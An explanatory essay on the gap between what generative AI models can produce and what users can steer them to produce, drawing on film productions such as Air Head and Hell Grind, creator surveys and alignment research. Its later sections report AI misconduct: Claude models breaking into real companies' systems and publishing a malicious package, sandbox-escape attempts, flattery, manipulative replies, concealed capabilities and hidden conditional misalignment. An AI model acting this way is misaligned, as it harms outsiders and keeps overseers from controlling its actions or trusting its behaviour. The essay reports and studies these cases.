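Filmmakers often need one particular shot, and some have described in detail what it took to get it. In early 2024, OpenAI let a few production teams use its video model Sora before release. Shy Kids, a company in Toronto, made *Air Head*, a film of about a minute and a half whose main character has a yellow balloon for a head. fxguide interviewed Patrick Cederberg, who handled the post-production, for its article *Actually using SORA* (2024).

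This version of Sora accepted only text, which ChatGPT expanded before the video model received it. Nothing carried over from one clip to the next, so the team described the character's clothes and the balloon in great detail every time. The balloon was still sometimes the wrong color or had a face on it, and it often came with a string that hung down the character's shirt. The team had to remove the strings and faces afterward. Balloons usually have strings, so the unwanted strings fit the idea that common combinations override the request, although the prompts may not have ruled them out.

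Movement was also unreliable. Cederberg estimated that a request for a camera pan worked about six times in ten, and a shot with several such requirements would succeed less often. One shot was supposed to move up from the character's jeans to the balloon, but Sora kept the balloon in the frame throughout, so the team generated a tall picture and moved a smaller frame up it during editing. Many clips also looked like slow motion, at 50% to 75% of normal speed, though nobody had asked for that.

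Cederberg guessed that the team had generated about 300 times as much footage as it used. For a 90-second film, that would be 7.5 hours of footage, or between 1,350 and 2,700 clips of 10 to 20 seconds. But Cederberg also spoke of "hundreds" of clips, and even 900 clips of 20 seconds would total only 200 times the film's length.

Some of the excess was deliberate. Like documentary makers, the team collected plenty of footage and then worked out how to cut it together. They had a script but could adapt the film to what Sora produced, which is harder for someone with a client's fixed storyboard. This flexibility helps explain how three people finished the film in about two weeks.

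Sora also refused some requests because of OpenAI's copyright rules. It rejected an "Aronofsky type shot", a reference to the director Darren Aronofsky, and a "Hitchcock zoom", a standard term for a camera technique. The obstacle here was a restriction OpenAI had chosen, though OpenAI probably hadn't meant to block ordinary film vocabulary.

### Larger productions in 2025 and 2026

Later teams had better models but still discarded most of what they generated. In May 2026, the video platform Higgsfield presented *Hell Grind*, a 95-minute action fantasy, at a side event in Cannes during the film festival. Screen International reported that the filmmakers generated 16,181 clips to make the 253 finished shots in the first 25 minutes, or about 64 clips per shot. Each clip lasted about 15 seconds, according to Creative Bloq's *The future is one person making a whole film*. They therefore generated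 about 67 hours of footage, roughly 160 times the length of the finished 25 minutes.

The prompts were often around 3,000 words long. They specified the camera, lens and lighting, and some included instructions to respect gravity, such as "no floating props". Higgsfield's chief executive, Alex Mashrabov, still compared the process to a slot machine, as Cederberg had two years earlier. Some shots took hundreds of attempts to get the characters' positions and actions right. Since the prompts were so detailed, a lack of information was probably not the only reason for the difficulty.

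TheWrap's *How Coca-Cola Made Its AI Christmas Ad With 5 Specialists* (2025) reports that five people sorted through more than 70,000 clips in 30 days to make the company's 2025 holiday advertisement, or about 470 clips per person per day. They generated still images, animated them, then adjusted the colors and cleaned up errors. The tools included Sora, Veo 3 and Luma AI, according to Mondal's *AI is a force multiplier, says Coca-Cola’s Pratik Thakar amid holiday-ad backlash* (2025).

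*AI Filmmaking*, a guide from invideo, which sells video software, reports that the makers of an animated episode generated 164 clips with Seedance 2.0 and used 41 of them.

| Production | Finished length | Clips generated | Clips per finished minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Air Head* | 1.5 minutes | hundreds | hundreds |
| Coca-Cola advertisement | about 1 minute | more than 70,000 | about 70,000 |
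| *Hell Grind*, first part | 25 minutes | 16,181 | 647 |
| Horror short | about 1.5 minutes | about 400 | about 270 |
| Animated episode | 3 minutes | 164 | 55 |

Differences this large must depend on how ambitious the shots are, how exacting the makers are and how many attempts they can make, as well as on the models. Teams may also discard acceptable clips, for example by generating ten versions and keeping only the best. These figures are therefore a poor measure of how much control has improved since 2024.

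They also leave out the shots that a team gave up on. Marketing Brew's *Inside the making of one of Coca-Cola's controversial holiday commercials* (2024) reports that the studio Silverside limited the number of people on screen in one of Coca-Cola's 2024 advertisements because the tools still had trouble making them look realistic. The studio changed its goal to suit the model, which a count of discarded clips would not show.

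The savings are hard to assess because nobody made the same film with and without generative AI. Higgsfield says *Hell Grind* cost less than $500,000 and took 15 people about two weeks, after several years of work on the idea and the script. The company made the film to promote its platform, and its estimate that a comparable conventional film would cost $50 million is only a guess.

Coca-Cola's marketing chief said that the company's 2025 AI campaign took about a month instead of a year and cost less, according to The Decoder's *Coca-Cola once again turns to AI*. But Dataconomy reported that about 100 people worked on it, roughly as many as on the company's earlier advertisements without AI, so generating clips quickly evidently did not remove the need for a large team.

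Coca-Cola moved away from AI-generated advertisements for its 2026 holiday campaign. Kelly (2026), in *Coca-Cola pivots from divisive AI-generated ads for holiday campaign*, connects this with the public backlash against its earlier AI-generated ads. Viewers may object to the use of AI however well the makers controlled the output, so the decision isn't evidence about control.

### Surveys of creative professionals

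Surveys include far more people than these productions do, but their questions are mostly about speed, satisfaction and income. In March 2026, Adobe and the research firm Advanis surveyed more than 400 creative professionals. Nearly nine in ten said generative AI had made their work better (Adobe, *Creatives say AI is helping them meet growing demand for content*, 2026). The share who could produce content at least 50% faster had risen from 42% in August 2025 to 58% (Adobe, *AI helps creative pros meet growing demand*, 2026). In a separate survey for *The Human Creativity Benchmark* (2026), 66% of creative professionals said AI had increased their earnings.

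Adobe sells AI tools and has an interest in favorable results. *The state of the creative industry 2026* (2026), a survey of 882 creative professionals by the trade magazine Creative Boom, is less positive. It describes a tired and anxious profession that uses AI tools it doesn't trust. Both accounts can be right, since a tool that often produces the wrong result can still save time if each attempt is quick and the user can correct it.

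Adobe's larger survey of more than 16,000 creators in eight countries supports this. Three quarters called creative AI integrated or essential to their work, 9to5Mac (2026) reports. They generally said it made them faster, but that its outputs still often needed significant editing and that keeping control of the final result was essential. Much of that control evidently comes from editing the output afterward, as it did for the makers of *Air Head*.

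These figures don't show how often professionals get the result they asked for, or why they don't. Professionals may not know why themselves. *How Creatives Approach GenAI Image Generation* (2026) cites earlier research in which users were often unsure whether their prompt or the model's limits had caused a disappointing picture. It would therefore be hard to distinguish a steerability gap from a producibility gap even with a survey that asked directly about control.

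## What the gap means for AI alignment

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. A steerability gap can have many causes, some of which have little to do with the dangers that alignment researchers worry about. The gap still looks like a failure of alignment, because the model could have given the user something better.

### A test with two conditions

Researchers often call a model aligned with a user if it intends to do what the user wants. It is unclear whether a neural network intends anything, so OpenAI's researchers replaced intention with two abilities in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper that introduced the programming model Codex. Suppose a model outputs B when the user would have preferred A. By their test, it is misaligned if

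- it is capable of outputting A, and
- it is capable of distinguishing situations where the user wants A from situations where the user wants B.

"Capable" here covers anything that a better prompt, a change to the model's internal workings or a little extra training would bring out, as long as the model already has the underlying ability. Vafa and colleagues' steerability gap has no equivalent of the second condition, because it does not consider whether the model can work out what the user wants. The researchers offer the two conditions as sufficient for misalignment, so a model that does not meet both could still be misaligned in some other way.

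A test of Codex used 158 programming problems. Each prompt showed three solved examples before the problem, and the solutions were correct in some prompts and contained subtle bugs in others. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples, and the difference grew with model size. Instructing it to write correct code regardless of the earlier bugs helped only a little.

The results after correct examples show that Codex could do better, so the first condition holds. The researchers assumed the second, expecting that a little training would teach Codex to recognize the instruction. They thought it unlikely that the bugs had simply confused the model, because its training data already contained plenty of faulty code.

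The same test gives different results for three failures from earlier sections. When Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium draws six cribs instead of twenty, it is hard to call the model misaligned, because it may lack the ability to connect a large number with a picture at all. It often drew the right number when Yue and Vance added a faint grid to the noise, but the grid supplied the count. The encoded prompt contains enough information to rank large numbers fairly well, but ranking twenty above twelve is easier than telling twenty from nineteen.

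An unrequested change of tone comes closer to misalignment. When Chang and colleagues asked language models to make a text harder to read, the models tended to make it more formal too, even when told to change nothing else. The models can presumably understand that instruction, and they sometimes came closer to the goal when given several attempts. In those cases they meet both conditions, since they understand the request and could follow it more closely. But if every attempt changes the tone, the model may be unable to separate tone from reading difficulty. And if the user never mentioned tone, they may not have minded the change.

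ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins easily meets both conditions, at least for users who didn't want them. One added instruction suppressed the habit, so the model could avoid them and could recognize a request to do so. Yet this is probably the least harmful of the three failures, and the model was producing what OpenAI's reward signal had favored. The test can identify misalignment, but it doesn't measure how serious the problem is or show where in development it began.

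### A small case of a larger problem

The Codex researchers were looking for problems that would persist or worsen as models became more capable, because such problems are likely to matter most in the long run. On this view, a model that copies bugs it could have avoided is an early and fairly harmless example of a problem that would be dangerous in a more powerful system.

Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, also connects everyday control with the problem of AI systems going rogue. Carlsmith proposes four steps toward systems that don't, and the first is to make them follow instructions on safe inputs, which are situations where a system couldn't successfully go rogue even if it tried. Requests for pictures of cribs or more readable news stories are safe inputs.

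The training experiments support part of this view. Developers who can't predict the side effects of training in harmless cases, such as the goblins, have little reason to expect to predict them in dangerous ones.

However, good results on safe inputs don't show what a model would do on dangerous ones, so Carlsmith's plan continues past the first step. A model can also do badly on safe inputs without being dangerous. For example, an image generator that can't count to twenty fails because it lacks a skill, not because it is trying to escape human control.

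In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025) says he thinks most current language models are "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones. These views are consistent only if ordinary failures to follow a prompt are a small part of the alignment problem, or a separate problem.

The finding that the gap grew with model size is also weaker evidence than it may seem. OpenAI had trained Codex to continue code, not to follow instructions, and a larger model is better at matching the quality of the code it continues, whether good or bad. Post-training has since changed how models respond to instructions, so the trend need not hold for current models.

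### What better models and interfaces can fix

A more optimistic view is that the gap comes mainly from limits in the models' abilities or the interface, and will shrink as both improve. One reason to expect this, given in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (Bowman, 2023), is that as models become better at using human language and concepts, they also become better at learning what their developers want to teach them. Many control techniques work better on larger models, at least for simple tasks.

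Much of the later evidence is consistent with this. Larger and newer models did better in several of the automated tests, and better interfaces helped people get closer to their goals without any change to the image or video model.

But larger models and newer training have reduced side effects much less. A better interface also helps only while someone is using it, so it is a poor solution for models that work for hours without supervision.

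Bowman also argues that the problem gets harder as models become more capable, because they can better recognize the circumstances in which they were trained. They are therefore more likely to learn to behave as developers expect in those circumstances and differently in others. Some models agree with whatever opinion the user expresses, and some are more likely to endorse common misconceptions when the user seems less educated. Bowman suspects that problems like these contributed to the manipulative replies of Microsoft's early Bing Chat, which the company had tested extensively before launch.

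### Steering techniques since 2023

Bowman concluded that "there are no reliable techniques for steering the behavior of LLMs" (large language models). Prompting, training on example answers and reinforcement learning produced useful systems, but Bowman objected that they couldn't guarantee appropriate behavior in every plausible situation, or even make a model try to behave as well as its abilities allowed.

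The statement that generative AI models can produce more than users can control is now out of date for everyday instructions. Leading models nearly always meet simple requirements such as a word limit, and developers have become better at correcting known faults. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods significantly reduced the faults, and they also worked on a test the agents hadn't used and on models up to 4.7 times as large. These methods also outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

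These faults were easy targets in one respect, because public tests for them already existed. An agent could try a method, train the model for about half an hour and check the score, which it couldn't do for a fault nobody had noticed.

A correction can also be less complete than it looks. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common remedies for emergent misalignment, including further training on helpful and harmless answers, may only hide it until something in the context triggers it. A model can pass the usual test questions and still give harmful answers in a setting that resembles the original bad training, which is close to what Bowman had predicted. The finding casts doubt on quick recoveries such as the one Wang and colleagues achieved with 120 good examples.

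Bowman was later first author on a more reassuring assessment, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). It puts the risk that the company's deployed models would contribute to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions at "very low, but not fully negligible". The 2023 statement still holds as a claim about guarantees, since a model can pose little risk even if nobody can guarantee what it will do.

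### Whose control counts

The steerability gap and the Codex test both take the user's wishes as the standard. This works for requests involving compasses and headlines, but some users want to do harm. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in which people tried to use its Claude models for cyberattacks, scams, surveillance and other harm. A perfectly steerable model would have served them as well as it serves everyone else. InstructGPT was a small-scale example of this, since it followed requests for toxic text more closely than GPT-3 did.

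AI companies act on this view when they deliberately reduce steerability by training a model to refuse some requests. Suppose a complete answer to a request for malicious software is worth 10 points to the user and −100 to everyone else, while a refusal is worth 0 to both. If the model can produce either, a refusal leaves the user with a steerability gap of 10 and everyone else with a gap of 0. If the model complies, the gaps are 0 and 100. A measurement that includes only the user's gap would therefore record the refusal as a failure.

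The developer's interests may differ from both the user's and society's. Flattering advice can please the user and raise the developer's ratings, but if it makes the user less willing to repair a conflict, it also affects people who never used the product. When Gemini generated historical pictures, the developer's wishes overrode the users'.

Giving users more control over a model doesn't necessarily make it more aligned, and can make it less so. But alignment still requires someone to be able to steer the model. A developer who wants a model to refuse dangerous requests and accept harmless ones faces the same difficulties as a user who wants twenty cribs, including side effects and training that rewards the wrong thing. The two can also conflict, since a user who finds a jailbreak takes some control away from the developer. It is therefore useful to know who can get what from a model, which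 an average score for following instructions doesn't show.

### Abilities that tests may miss

When a model can produce an output but hardly ever does, designers get frustrated, and people testing whether the model is dangerous have reason to distrust their results. In an early example from Bowman, GPT-3 solved hard problems better when asked to write out its reasoning, but researchers discovered this only several months after the model's broad release, so any earlier test of its reasoning would have underestimated it.

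Tests can also miss rare successes by chance. If a model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, 100 attempts have only about a 10% chance of including a success, yet a million uses would produce about 1,000. Most users would gain little from such an unreliable ability, but an attacker looking for a working exploit can check each attempt automatically and needs only one success.

Evaluators also often have fewer resources than users. FAR.AI's summary of its *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) lists evaluations that use only a fraction of the computing power of real deployment among the weaknesses of current methods.

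METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, ran into a related problem when it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. It could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, mainly because the model did so well that METR would have needed more hard tasks. But METR also saw Mythos 5 occasionally misinterpret nuanced instructions in difficult tasks. Such mistakes can make a model look less able than it is, since it might succeed with clearer instructions. METR still thought Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks.

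The problem persists with newer tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), another METR publication, concludes that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

A model might even conceal an ability. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but acknowledges as a limitation of its analysis that these capabilities may be stronger than the company believes. More attempts would do less to reveal a concealed ability, because the failures would not be random.

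Measuring what a model is inclined to do is harder still. Cotra (2026) says in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for testing whether increasingly powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on them.

None of this shows that current models have great hidden abilities. But an evaluator who doesn't see a model do anything dangerous still has to judge how hard a determined user would try to make it do so.

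### From outputs to actions

A person can inspect a picture or a paragraph and discard it, as the makers of *Hell Grind* did with most of their clips. AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running programs and using websites, may act before anyone checks what they are doing.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave them access. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, then used credentials leaked from one of them to get into a security company's database.

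Anthropic found that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on and were willing to risk harm to complete the task. It found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight. The harm to outsiders was a side effect, like an unwanted change of tone, though far more serious.

The Codex test distinguishes between two of the incidents. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. But when it was shown the same evidence without its earlier work, it was much more likely to recognize that the system was real, and it stopped when the evidence was unambiguous. So it seems to have been able to recognize that it should stop, and to do so.

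Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognized that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. The instructions hadn't specified which systems the model could attack, and it attacked much less often when given clues that it wasn't authorized. Missing information partly explains the attacks, although a careful person would have checked before attacking a real company.

In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to believe that their targets were simulated. In September, it said it should not have relied so heavily on the models' statements about what they believed. Its tests before release had not indicated misalignment this severe.

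The assessment gives some evidence that the problem shrinks as models improve. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The lower figure is hard to interpret because the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the situation was simulated.

Greater ability alone doesn't explain the improvement. In other tests, Mythos 5 tried to escape its restricted environment in 59% of runs, compared with 35% for the earlier Opus 4.8 and none for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic suspects the main difference is how much training rewarded models for exploiting loopholes, but it hasn't confirmed this.

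In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. They credited this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. The company had the right to veto or redact their review but removed nothing.

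If the risk is low because models have limited ability, better control won't necessarily reduce it. Suppose a new model fails in 30% of dangerous situations instead of 80%, but each failure does three times as much harm. The expected harm then rises from 0.8 to 0.9 units per situation. The gap could therefore be shrinking, as the optimists say, while the danger from the remaining gap grows.

The argument from limited ability also depends on measurements that are becoming less certain. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined a different part of the report with much more access to private data. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.
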